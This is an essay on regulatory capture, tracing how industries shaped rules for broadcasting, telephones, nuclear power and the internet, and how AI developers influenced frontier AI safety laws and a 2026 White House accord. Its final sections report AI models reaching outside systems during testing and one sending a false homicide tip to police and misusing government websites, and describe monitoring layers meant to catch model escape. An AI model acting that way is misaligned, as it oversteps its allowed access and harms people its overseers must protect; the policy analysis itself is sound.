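In 1925 the government asked a committee under the Earl of Crawford what should happen when the company's licence expired. The committee wanted to keep the monopoly because it considered the American system unsuited to Britain, but it wanted to end the manufacturers' ownership. It objected to any governing body made up of people with particular interests, warning that "compromise and even conflict might ensue owing to division of allegiance". UK Parliament records show that the Postmaster General read this passage to the Commons.

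Such a conflict had already occurred when some manufacturers, who had planned to sell expensive sets, opposed new stations that people could hear on cheap ones. The committee also rejected direct government control, since a minister would lack the freedom to choose performers and follow changes in taste. It recommended a public corporation whose governors would have no other interests to promote.

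The manufacturers put up little resistance, and their trade association told the committee that it also wanted a more broadly based body. The Post Office thought the market for receivers was nearing saturation, which would have given the firms less reason to care about programmes. John Reith, whom the manufacturers employed as the company's general manager, had suggested a public corporation as early as 1923. He believed that only a monopoly run as a public service could maintain moral and cultural standards. Coase credits Reith with winning over informed opinion, so Reith probably did more than anyone else to end the manufacturers' ownership.

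The British Broadcasting Corporation (BBC) replaced the company on 1 January 1927. Shareholders got back the £71,536 they had invested. The company's chairman became the corporation's vice-chairman, and Reith stayed in charge. The manufacturers could still sell receivers, the business they cared about, in a country with more than two million licence holders, but they lost their say over programmes and the power of the stations. The Postmaster General could forbid any broadcast, and at first he told the corporation to avoid political, industrial and religious controversy. In the United States, manufacturers had founded NBC only months before the corporation replaced the company.

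### Telephones and the telegraph monopolies

European governments already ran the telegraph when the telephone arrived, and they treated the new device as a kind of telegraph.

| Country | Who ran the telegraph | Who ran the first public telephone networks | When the state took over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | The state | The state | It ran the service from the start |
| France | The state | Private companies | 1889 |
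| Britain | The state | Private companies | 1912 |
| United States | Private companies | Private companies | 1918, for one year |

The French state had the clearest claim to control the telephone. A law of 1837 punished anyone who transmitted signals without permission, whether by telegraph or "by any other means", so it covered the telephone almost forty years before Bell's patent. According to *State Traditions in Institutional Reform* (Marino, 2004), officials doubted that the telephone would be profitable and wanted private firms to find out. The first licences, issued in 1879, lasted only five years. The state set the charges, took 10 per cent of the income and could buy the network at any time. The companies carried the financial risk but had almost no control over the rules.

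Three companies applied, and they merged by the end of 1880. With short licences and fixed charges, the merged company had little reason to build lines in the countryside, so officials could present the state as the only operator that would serve everyone. In 1886 the company asked for a 35-year concession, and parliament refused. In 1888 Limoges agreed to pay for the initial construction of its network. Other towns could do the same, so the state no longer had to risk much of its own money. In July 1889 parliament authorised the government to buy the company's networks for 10 million francs.

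Germany's postmaster general, Heinrich von Stephan, saw a use for the telephone at once, because villages could operate one without a trained telegraphist. By the end of 1879, his service had connected 788 places too small to support an ordinary telegraph office. When an American Bell company began building lines in 1880, Stephan declared that private companies could not run public networks, although German law mentioned only the telegraph. Bismarck, the chancellor, backed him, mainly because building a network would be cheaper than buying one from private owners later. Parliament provided a legal basis for the ban in 1892.

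German cities and heavy industry had lost any chance to run public telephone networks, but they still influenced the rules as neighbours and customers. Breslau won a court case in 1894 over the government's power to put up lines on local territory. An 1899 law gave the telephone service rights of way, but cities and heavy industry obtained a clause through parliament that made the service pay to protect its lines from the electrical interference of trams and power cables.

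In Britain a court ruled in 1880 that a telephone was legally a telegraph, which brought it under the Post Office's monopoly. The Post Office licensed private companies in return for a tenth of their receipts, partly to make up for lost telegraph business. It bought their long-distance lines in 1896 and took over the main firm, the National Telephone Company, when its licence ran out at the end of 1911. Webb's *Development of the Telephone in Europe*, which is hostile to this policy, traces its problems to the government's purchase of the telegraphs in 1869.

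A larger comparison supports Webb on that point. Wallsten (2005), in *Returning to Victorian competition, ownership, and regulation*, assembled data on European telephone systems of the period and found that the state's involvement in the telegraph was the main determinant of whether it controlled the telephone. An existing monopoly gave a government the right to take over, but when it did so depended on its willingness to spend money. Germany used its power immediately, while Britain waited more than thirty years.

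Wallsten also gives reason to doubt the French officials' case for nationalisation. Countries with competing companies, and with governments that did not threaten to seize their assets, had more telephones and lower prices, even in rural areas. Wallsten (2001), in *Ringing in the 20th Century*, had already found that countries with state monopolies had substantially fewer telephones than countries with private monopolies, after allowing for income. Licences that let the state take a firm's assets, like the French ones of 1879, were also associated with fewer telephones. These are correlations, and governments that expected private companies to fail may have been quicker to nationalise. Still, the findings suggest that the French service might have reached more villages if the state had offered its licensee better terms.

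### Nuclear engineers in France and Japan

France nationalised most of its electricity supply in 1946 under a single state utility, Électricité de France (EDF). A state research body, the Atomic Energy Commission, was already working on reactors. Members of the Corps des Mines, an elite corps of state engineers, held senior posts in the industry ministry and across the nuclear sector. When France chose its reactor design in 1969, the main dispute was between two public bodies. EDF preferred an American water-cooled type and prevailed over the Atomic Energy Commission, which wanted to keep its own gas-cooled one.

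In March 1974, after the rise in oil prices, French Prime Minister Pierre Messmer announced a huge programme to build nuclear reactors without first putting it to a vote in parliament. EDF eventually ran 58 reactors. The office that regulated their safety was part of the industry ministry and was led by engineers from the Corps des Mines. Parliament did not make the regulator independent until 2006.

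Private companies in France never had much control over nuclear rules. Engineers had a great deal of control and kept it for decades because they worked for the state. A strong state can therefore shorten the control of firms while prolonging that of engineers. The same happened to a lesser degree at the BBC, where the engineers stayed on when the manufacturers left.

Japan left its reactors mainly to private regional utilities, the largest of which was the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). From 2001 their safety regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power to the cooling systems at TEPCO's Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down.

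Japan's parliament appointed ten people from outside the nuclear regulator, including doctors, lawyers and a seismologist, to investigate. They held 900 hours of hearings and reported in July 2012. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*, they found that the relationship between NISA and TEPCO amounted to regulatory capture. In their summary, reproduced in beSpacific's *Report*, they blamed "collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO" and faulted the system rather than the competence of any individual. They also described how the utilities had used their trade federation to resist new safety rules, and how regulators had gone along with this. This evidence comes much closer to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test than Olney's letter does, because it covers both the industry's actions and the regulator's response.

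The inquiry's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, went further in his foreword to the English edition and blamed habits of obedience in Japanese culture. This is less convincing, because the American Atomic Energy Commission also promoted the industry it regulated and kept quiet about worrying results from its tests of emergency cooling. Combining promotion and regulation seems a better explanation than national character, but it cannot be the whole explanation, since France combined them for decades without an accident on that scale. French plants also face much smaller earthquakes and tsunamis.

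Regulatory capture proved very expensive for the utilities. In September 2012 Japan replaced its nuclear regulator, NISA, with a new one outside the industry ministry, and no Japanese reactor ran between September 2013 and August 2015.

### China's internet

China first connected fully to the internet in 1994, after engineers elsewhere had settled the main protocols. In 1996 the government ordered all international traffic to pass through gateways belonging to the Ministry of Posts and Telecommunications, which already ran the telephone network. The state gained control of the new technology through an existing monopoly, as in Europe a century earlier.

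The gateways let the state filter traffic without owning the websites. When someone in Shanghai tries to open a blocked foreign news site, their computer first requests the site's address from the domain name system. Filtering equipment on the network detects the request and sends back a false address, which usually arrives before the real one, and the computer accepts it. If the computer already has the correct address, the equipment can discard the traffic or send forged messages that make both ends close the connection. The forgeries work because the early protocols had no way to check who had sent a message. Engineers later developed a way to encrypt the name of the site a browser requests, and in 2020 China began blocking connections that used it.

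The Chinese government writes the rules on online content, and companies enforce them. Since 2000 commercial websites have needed a licence and have had to remove prohibited material, a broad category that includes anything officials consider harmful to national unity or social stability. Platforms employ large numbers of censors to apply the rules, much as Boeing's employees certified aircraft for the FAA, but a Chinese platform that applies them too loosely can lose its licence. In 2010 Google stopped censoring its Chinese search results and redirected users to its Hong Kong site, which the mainland filters could then restrict.

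China has nevertheless kept the shared protocols and domain name system, and Chinese engineers, many of them from Huawei, help write standards at the IETF. Its attempts to replace shared standards with its own have had little success. In 2003 it ordered makers of wireless equipment to use a Chinese encryption standard, but suspended the order the next year after American objections. In 2019 Huawei and Chinese partners proposed a new set of internet protocols, called New IP, at the United Nations' telecommunications agency, which did not adopt it. A government can filter a network at its borders and tolerate the losses, but incompatible protocols would cut its exporters off from their customers. Here the technology does seem to limit what even a very powerful state will choose.

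### Copying, war and wealth

Across these cases, an existing ministry or state utility tends to shorten the period in which private firms control the rules. The evidence is best for the telephone, where Wallsten could compare many countries. Even there, the countries' choices were not independent, because governments watched each other. When the German parliament debated the telephone monopoly in 1891, the year before passing the law, one member defended it by pointing out that most other countries had a telegraph monopoly. A Canadian inquiry toured Europe to compare broadcasting systems and found those of Britain and Germany especially well organised, according to the bulletin Education by Radio.

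Governments could also misread each other. Britain's system was partly a reaction to an American problem that had barely begun. British ministers justified strict limits on broadcasters by pointing to "chaos" on the American airwaves. Prosser traces the word to Hoover's warning of February 1922, which was about millions of people using radio for private telephone calls. The first report he found of American broadcasting stations interfering with each other dates from that October, after the British firms had agreed to form their company.

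War and defence also complicate the comparison. Britain's armed services sat on the committee that allocated wavelengths and were reluctant to give any to broadcasting. France's Atomic Energy Commission worked on nuclear weapons as well as power, while Japan, which had surrendered after two atomic bombings, built only civilian reactors. Military secrecy may have protected French engineers from outside scrutiny as much as state ownership did. Wealth matters too, because richer countries can afford more telephones under any system. Wallsten had two decades of data from across a continent and could adjust for income, but two nuclear programmes are too few for a similar adjustment.

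## Studies that measure industry influence

American states in the 1900s are easier to compare with one another than European countries are, because they shared a currency, a census and the same main telephone company. They began regulating telephones at different times and in different ways. Wallsten (2007) used those differences in *Telecommunications Regulation in U.S. States* to estimate how the new state commissions affected telephone service.

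### State telephone commissions

By Wallsten's count, only Louisiana had a commission with authority over telephone companies in 1902, and 39 states had one by 1913. (His table also gives dates before 1902 for Mississippi and North Carolina, so the first figure may be three.) AT&T summarised every state's laws in 1911 and 1913 to keep track of the regulation it faced. Wallsten turned these summaries into yes-or-no answers, such as whether a commission could set rates, order companies to connect their lines or forbid a merger, and combined them with federal telephone censuses from 1902, 1907 and 1912. He then compared each state with itself in other years and subtracted the growth common to all states, so that a state that was poor throughout would not distort the result.

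Each year that a state had regulated telephones was associated with about 0.003 fewer telephones per person, or 0.03 over ten years. That is a large shortfall, since the national average rose only from 0.03 to 0.09 over the whole period. But the ten-year figure is mostly extrapolation, because the study's table shows at most three states that had regulated telephones for ten years by 1912.

More surprisingly, states that required a commission's approval for telephone mergers had about 0.03 more telephones per person than Wallsten would otherwise have expected. He suggests that the requirement slowed AT&T's purchases of competitors and prolonged competition. His estimates using a direct measure of competition are consistent with this, but they cover only two of the three census years, and most are too uncertain to rule out chance.

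Wallsten measured telephones and calls, so the study does not show how commissions affected prices. About three quarters of southern states regulated rates, compared with fewer than a fifth of states elsewhere. Most southern commissioners were elected, which gave them a reason to keep rates low. A company with market power could also have lobbied for a high fixed rate, which would stop newcomers from undercutting it.

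Wallsten offers two explanations for the shortfall. One is that commissions helped AT&T build its monopoly, which fits Vail's offer to accept regulation in return for protection from competition. The other is that unfamiliar laws made companies cautious about investing. The figures are consistent with both, and they stop in 1912, before Bell bought most of the telephones it acquired from rivals. The merger result also conflicts with the later federal record, in which the Interstate Commerce Commission approved nearly every telephone merger it reviewed. State commissions may have been stricter, or the rule may have reflected the strength of independents, since about half the states that had it were in the Midwest, where independents had more subscribers than Bell.

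### Business comments on federal rules

Wallsten measured what happened to customers, but political scientists have tried to measure influence more directly, using the comments that American agencies must invite before they make most rules final. Coders read each comment and record whether the commenter wanted more or less regulation than the draft rule contained. They then compare the draft with the final rule to see which way it moved. Suppose an agency proposes that lorry drivers rest for ten hours between shifts. Haulage firms ask for eight, a union asks for twelve, and the final rule requires nine. One case proves little, but if rules usually move towards what firms requested, firms probably have influence.

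Yackee and Yackee (2006) studied almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 federal rules from 1994 to 2001. They found that business comments had an important influence on the content of final rules and that other comments did not. Business influence grew with business's share of the comments. These findings contradicted earlier studies. The sample was a small fraction of the rules that federal agencies issue.

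The category "business" is a larger problem for the question of control. It includes both Thomas Carter and AT&T, and both the railways and the lorry companies. Many of the rules in the case histories settled disputes between firms, and a study that groups all firms together cannot show which of them won. Business comments may also succeed because they contain engineering data or point out a mistake, which is what the comment period is for.

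Influence seems to depend on who else is paying attention. In *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations*, Yackee (2006) studied forty rules and 1,444 comments and found that congressional attention limited interest groups' influence, while presidential attention did not. This supports Weingast's view that producers do best when elected politicians are not paying attention. The political scientist Maraam Dwidar said in an interview with the Niskanen Center, a think tank, that agencies are especially likely to change a rule when a coalition of different kinds of organisation asks for the change.

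Some lobbying takes place later, at the White House office (OIRA) that reviews major rules before agencies issue them. The Center for Progressive Reform's *New research affirms that corporate interest lobbying at OIRA holds sway* reports that 65 per cent of participants in the office's meetings with outsiders represented regulated industries and 12 per cent public interest groups. Rules discussed at these meetings were 29 per cent more likely to change. The attendance figures are strong evidence of unequal access, but the 29 per cent figure is weaker evidence of influence, because lobbyists have most reason to request a meeting when they think a rule can still be changed.

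Business appears less influential when measured by a different method. Sunlight Foundation's *Who has a say in Washington* (2014) reports on a count of the groups that policy historians credit with significant policy changes. Historians often named advocacy groups that claim to represent the public, although business groups are much more numerous, and reported influence had not grown with the number of lobbyists. But historians write about landmark changes, while studies of comments include rules that few people have heard of. Both sets of findings can be right if business has more influence over obscure rules than over landmark changes. The nuclear case fits this explanation. Environmentalists won a famous ruling over Calvert Cliffs, and decades later the industry regained influence over how the NRC inspected its plants.

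### A safety code without penalties

Firms also write rules for themselves. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) studies Responsible Care, a programme that the main American chemical trade association launched in October 1989. The industry needed better publicity after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30 to 14 per cent.

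Every member of the association had to adopt the programme's six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices but no pollution targets. Companies graded their own progress and did not need outside verification. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

King and Lenox used the emissions data that factories must report to the federal government. Their sample covered 3,606 factories, belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that one pound of the most dangerous counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the mildest. For each year and type of product, they estimated what a factory of a given size would normally emit, and scored each factory on the difference. A plant that emitted 130 units when 100 was normal for its size and product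 counted as dirty, even if a much larger plant emitted 500.

Members tended to be large and well known, and to pollute more than similar companies. Once the programme began, they improved more slowly than non-members. From 1990 the annual rate at which non-members cut their emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while the members' rate rose by less than two. Emissions across the industry still fell by nearly half over the decade, and members' emissions fell too.

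There is good evidence that the programme failed to speed up improvement. The evidence that it slowed members down is weaker, because one of the main negative results disappeared when King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier. The study measured routine pollution rather than the accidents people feared after Bhopal, which are too rare to compare in this way.

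The result agrees with the history of nuclear power. King and Lenox point out that INPO, the utilities' inspection body, was backed by a regulator that could punish a plant, as it did at Peach Bottom. The result also matters for the preemption model, in which a voluntary scheme prevents a law only if the public expects firms to keep to it. Responsible Care gave the public little reason to expect that. By 2002 the chemical industry had apparently accepted part of the criticism. In *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (Duke Chronicle, 2002), its representative replied that the industry had replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security programme that third parties would verify. Lenox credited the industry's overall progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production.

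### Companies and delay at the IETF

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is easier to study than most rule-makers because it publishes its drafts, emails and lists of participants. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe 2012) links a slowdown in the IETF's work between 1993 and 2003 to the commercialisation of the internet. The private sector's share of participants grew from about half in 1993 to more than 80 per cent by 2001, and companies could profit if the group chose the design they were already building.

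Simcoe's 2010 manuscript uses 2,601 drafts from 249 working groups. For each group, he calculated the percentage of organisations on its mailing list with .com or .net addresses, which he called the "suit-to-beard" ratio. An important or difficult technology might both attract companies and take longer to finish, so he used the IETF's informational and experimental papers as a comparison. These go through the same process but carry no endorsement, which gives companies little reason to fight over them.

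Suppose a group's commercial share rises from 60 to 90 per cent. Its informational papers take 600 days before and after, while its standards go from 700 days to 934. The extra 234 days are probably the cost of companies arguing over whose design should win. That is Simcoe's main estimate, 7.8 days for each percentage point, and it implies that commercialisation added nearly eight months to a typical standard. Other methods gave higher or lower figures:

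| Method | Extra days per percentage point |
|---|---|
| All published documents | 7.8 |
| Only standards and other papers with similar characteristics | 6.8 |
| Only documents from the same working group | 5.4 |
| Adjusting for standards that authors downgraded to avoid a fight | 12.3 |

The delays were longest for protocols close to the applications people use, where companies had products at stake. Standards with an academic or non-profit author also took about five months longer, relative to other papers. Simcoe argues that a professor who cares about one standard has little to trade, whereas a large company can give way in one committee in return for a concession in another. The five-month difference became too uncertain to rely on when he compared documents within the same group.

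Delay is an indirect measure of influence, because some delay may produce better standards and a company can prolong an argument and still lose it. But Simcoe's findings support the account of the IETF as a place where any determined participant can delay a standard, and where companies had reasons to do so once there was money to be made.

Commercial participation cannot explain most of the slowdown since then. McQuistin, Karan and colleagues (2021), in *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment*, found that the time from first draft to publication rose from 469 days in 2001 to 1,170 in 2020. At Simcoe's rate, a rise from 80 to 100 per cent commercial participation would add only about 156 days, less than a quarter of the increase. McQuistin and colleagues point to growing complexity, since new standards cite more earlier ones and go through more revisions. Documents in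 a 2018 sample published by the RFC Editor took three years and four months on average, and spent all but six months of that in working groups.

Authorship has also changed, with Huawei and Google gaining influence, Nokia and Microsoft losing it, and the proportion of North American authors falling. Perkins (2024) reports in *An Empirical Analysis of the Internet Engineering Task Force with Computational Methods* that a small number of organisations employ a growing share of the most prolific authors, and that the best-connected tenth of participants send 60 per cent of the emails. According to *Who shapes Web standards?*, researchers have counted editors, group members and emails at the World Wide Web Consortium, and found each time that large companies, mostly American and European, predominate. The leading firms have changed, but builders have kept control over drafting.

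### Requests, outcomes and time

Agencies usually talk to interested groups before they publish a draft, and those groups can sometimes get a proposal softened or dropped. A company that succeeds at this stage has nothing left to ask for in its comments, so a study of comments would find no influence. Public comments would not show how AT&T kept its Western Electric contracts out of the FCC's control in 1934, or how William MacCracken moved between airlines and government. Studies of agency rules have also rarely examined people who move between regulator and industry. Interviews can reveal some of this private influence, as they have for AI policy, but the people interviewed may exaggerate or hide their part.

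Even a perfect record of what companies requested would not show whether the resulting rule was good. Large radio broadcasters wanted clear channels, for example, but rural listeners may have needed them too. Wallsten, and King and Lenox, avoid part of this problem by counting things the public cares about, such as telephones and toxic emissions, but their data don't include what each company asked the government for. The studies of comments record these requests but don't measure the results for the public. Carpenter and Moss's test for capture requires both kinds of evidence.

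Wallsten, King and Lenox, and Simcoe each cover about a decade, while AT&T kept most of its control over the American telephone network for more than seventy years. A study of AT&T could reach opposite conclusions depending on the decade it covered. Regulators approved almost every merger the company proposed from 1921 to 1931, but from 1968 to 1978 the FCC and the courts opened its network to other firms' equipment and long-distance calls.

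## How AI developers have shaped safety rules

Researchers who study public comments on agency rules rarely see what companies asked for before a draft existed. AI developers' influence is easier to trace because they published their own safety rules before any government required them, and legislators then borrowed from those rules.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. A few companies wrote frameworks voluntarily in 2023. By the end of 2025, California and New York had passed laws requiring them from the largest developers of frontier AI, the most capable models of the day.

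### From company policy to statute

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first well-known framework in September 2023, sorting models into safety levels. If tests showed that a model could seriously help someone make a biological weapon, for example, the company had to add stronger safeguards before releasing it, and to pause training if it could not. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed in December with a framework that rated risks from low to critical. Each company chose its own tests, judged its own results and could rewrite its policy at any time.

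At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries promised to publish safety frameworks, and more joined later, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The commitments copied the central idea of the 2023 policies, that each company names a level of risk it considers intolerable. In the most extreme cases, the companies promised not to "develop or deploy a model or system at all". The commitments added a deadline of early 2025, though nobody could punish a company that missed it, and a promise to take advice on the risk thresholds, including from home governments "as appropriate".

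Companies fought to keep general-purpose models like ChatGPT out of the European Union's AI Act. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, describes two attempts to weaken the Act, one by broadly exempting open-source models and the other by raising the computing threshold above which a model counts as advanced. The Act passed in 2024 with duties for the most powerful models. Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice published in July 2025. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the code requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria for managing risk.

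The code made the duty stricter but reduced what developers must publish. A regulator now sees the framework, while the public gets at most a summary, and only where publishing one helps to assess or reduce the risk. Meta refused to sign the code, but the Act still applies to the company.

California first considered a stricter bill, SB 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener. It would have required a safety plan and yearly outside audits, and barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked Wiener to drop a proposed state agency and to limit the penalties that could be imposed before any harm occurred. After he made most of these changes, the company wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and convened a group of experts, who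 wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025).

Wiener's second bill, SB 53, was meant to implement that advice. An early version required annual audits by independent third parties, according to the bill-tracking service Legiplex, but legislators removed the requirement before the final vote. Developers now only have to disclose what part outside evaluators played, "if any", as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains. An earlier Assembly committee analysis had called the bill "light-touch", and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called the version of 5 September "very light-touch". Anthropic endorsed the bill three days later. Technology companies had argued against compulsory audits in earlier fights, so their lobbying is the most likely reason for the cut, but Wiener had just lost one bill to a veto and might have made it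 unprompted.

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. It applies in full to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, a group Brookings estimates at roughly five to eight companies. These developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, and the law protects employees who raise concerns (MultiState, 2025). The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of the company's own framework.

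So the company drafts much of the rule and the state enforces it, which gives companies a reason to make vague promises. Suppose one developer promises that outside testers will have 30 days with every new model, and another promises "appropriate" testing. If the first releases a model after 20 days, it has broken its framework, but the second could probably release one after two days without breaking anything. The law limits how little a company can say by listing the subjects a framework must cover, but it is still unclear what counts as a violation.

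New York's RAISE Act began closer to SB 1047. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology companies lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul to veto or narrow it. She signed it in December after legislators agreed to replace much of the text with language close to California's. The new text dropped the prohibition and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. But New York gives developers 72 hours to report incidents, compared with 15 days in California.

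The duty to write a framework stayed in all of these texts through every round of lobbying, but legislators in both states gave up the provisions that would have let someone outside the company overrule the company. Legislators also removed outside audits from SB 53, though the companies soon began to propose them.

### What people close to the process reported

A bill's successive versions seldom show who made the changes. In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues put the question to people in a position to know. They conducted 17 anonymous interviews, including one group interview, with congressional staff, academics, advocates and think-tank experts, mostly in the United States. Their definition of capture was close to Carpenter and Moss's.

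| Channel of influence | What it means | Interviews that raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying and other direct participation in policymaking | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing the researchers whom officials consult | 10 |
| Information management | Shaping the information that reaches officials | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | Benefiting from officials' regard for the industry | 7 |
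| Media capture | Influencing news coverage | 7 |

Most interviewees feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none, whereas Stigler worried that big firms would obtain strict rules to keep out small ones. Most interviewees also did not think that American AI policy was already captured, and Wei and colleagues warn against drawing that conclusion while the rules are still under debate.

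The numbers count how many interviews raised a channel and don't measure how much policy it changed. The interviewers showed people a table of possible channels before asking which ones mattered, so listed channels were more likely to come up than unlisted ones. They found interviewees partly through referrals and invited nobody who then worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. Interviewees also named 14 different goals for AI regulation, so they might have disagreed about whether a given law was captured even if they knew all the facts. The interviews took place before the Seoul commitments, the SB 1047 veto and the later events described here.

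Other papers give some support to the high count for academic capture. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that much AI research comes from the companies that regulation would affect, or from academics with ties to them, and that calls to wait for better evidence can serve to delay rules. *Law Proofing the Future* describes how officials who know they lack expertise turn to the dominant companies for it. Neither shows that the resulting advice was wrong. In 2024, a government that refused to consult people who had worked with frontier models would have had few experts to consult.

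### The accord of 29 September 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during testing. On 29 September, at the White House, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. "Super Intelligence" is his administration's new name for AI.

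Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four steps, which the accord calls layers:

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, including whether it breaks into other systems.
- A separate internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes the problems they find.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
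- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure that repairs happen.

If a model escaped a test environment, for instance, the first layer should raise an alarm. The second should already have tested the alarm, the auditor should have checked both layers, and the board committee should make the managers act. But the accord has no penalties, and the companies don't have to publish the auditors' findings. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that some of the steps were already company practice.

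The text allows that governments might eventually "codify these steps into laws and regulations". According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while the White House adviser David Sacks treated the matter as settled. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

AI company leaders seem to have written the principles they agreed to at a meeting called by President Trump. Zuckerberg said they had drafted the list, according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). AT&T likewise chose its own concessions in Kingsbury's letter of 1913, and President Wilson praised it for volunteering. However, AT&T was facing a lawsuit and talk of nationalisation, while Trump had resisted new AI rules.

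Within three weeks, the White House was presenting one duty as compulsory, although the accord did not require it. After Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police and interacted improperly with government websites, the administration's Super Intelligence Force announced that companies must report such incidents and repair the harm, and that this was "not optional" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*).

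### What the companies ask for

The signatories agreed on the four layers but not on what a law should contain. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the policy statements of five developers.

| Company | Who would examine new models | Power to stop a release | Outside audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new agency | Yes, if the model poses a significant risk of catastrophic harm | Yes, with measures such as random assignment to keep assessors independent |
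| Google | An industry-funded body under government supervision | No discretionary power; developers certify themselves before a significantly more capable release | Yearly, by established audit firms |
| OpenAI | The existing federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with a larger role | Not addressed | Yes, as a requirement of every state law |
| Microsoft (statement from 2023) | A new regulator that licenses models and data centres | Yes, by withholding a licence | As part of licensing |
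| Meta | The government, which would receive partly trained models and company staff during training | No review before release | Not mentioned |

The differences would matter most when a company and its examiners disagreed. Suppose a developer is confident that its new model is safe, but outside testers think it could help terrorists. The agency Anthropic proposes could block the release. Under Google's plan, the developer would certify the model itself, and auditors would at first look mainly at whether it had followed its own procedures. The testing centre OpenAI proposes could report the danger, but OpenAI has not proposed what should happen next. Under Meta's plan, the government would already have seen the model, and the developer would release it on schedule. Zuckerberg has warned that the United States could lose its lead if releases were delayed "even by a month".

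Google's Federal AI Regulation Organization somewhat resembles INPO, the nuclear utilities' inspection body. INPO got results at the Peach Bottom plant only after the public regulator shut the plant down. Google's version would have no comparable threat behind it if its supervisor couldn't stop a release.

The companies also disagree about state laws. Anthropic opposes a federal law that would override them unless it is at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposal. OpenAI wants state laws to serve as a bridge to a national standard. This is a change for OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047 in 2024, arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier models.

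On 30 November 2026, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT, several AI developers went further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit, and government control over the pace of frontier development. The speed limit is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself without human guidance. According to *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training or release.

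OpenAI's request was vaguer. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) may exceed people. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Because the limits could rise over time, the education writer Downes (2026), in a piece with the same title, concluded that they amount to no limits at all. That conclusion is about right if the company judges its own safeguards, but too harsh if someone outside it does. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes the proposal as a call for the laboratories to agree among themselves, which would be weaker than a statute. The same day, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a British call for a global pact to keep humans in control.

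### Capture or coordination

Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He argued that large laboratories can absorb its fixed costs but small companies can't. If testing and audits cost $20 million a year, they would take a thousandth of the revenue of a developer earning $20 billion and all the revenue of a start-up earning $20 million. Peltzman made the same point about drug approval. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals generally met "a chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

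Amodei argues that voluntary restraint cannot reach a company that declines to take part: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." He thinks good practice also spreads without law. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some safety measure, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies soon take an interest. But he also describes commercial competition as a real pressure against good practice.

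In April 2025 OpenAI changed its safety framework to let it relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise to stop training whenever its safeguards fell short, arguing that a pause by one company would help nobody if the others carried on. These changes fit the preemption model, in which each firm would rather leave costly safety measures to its rivals. They are also a reason to give less weight to the voluntary commitments these companies make now.

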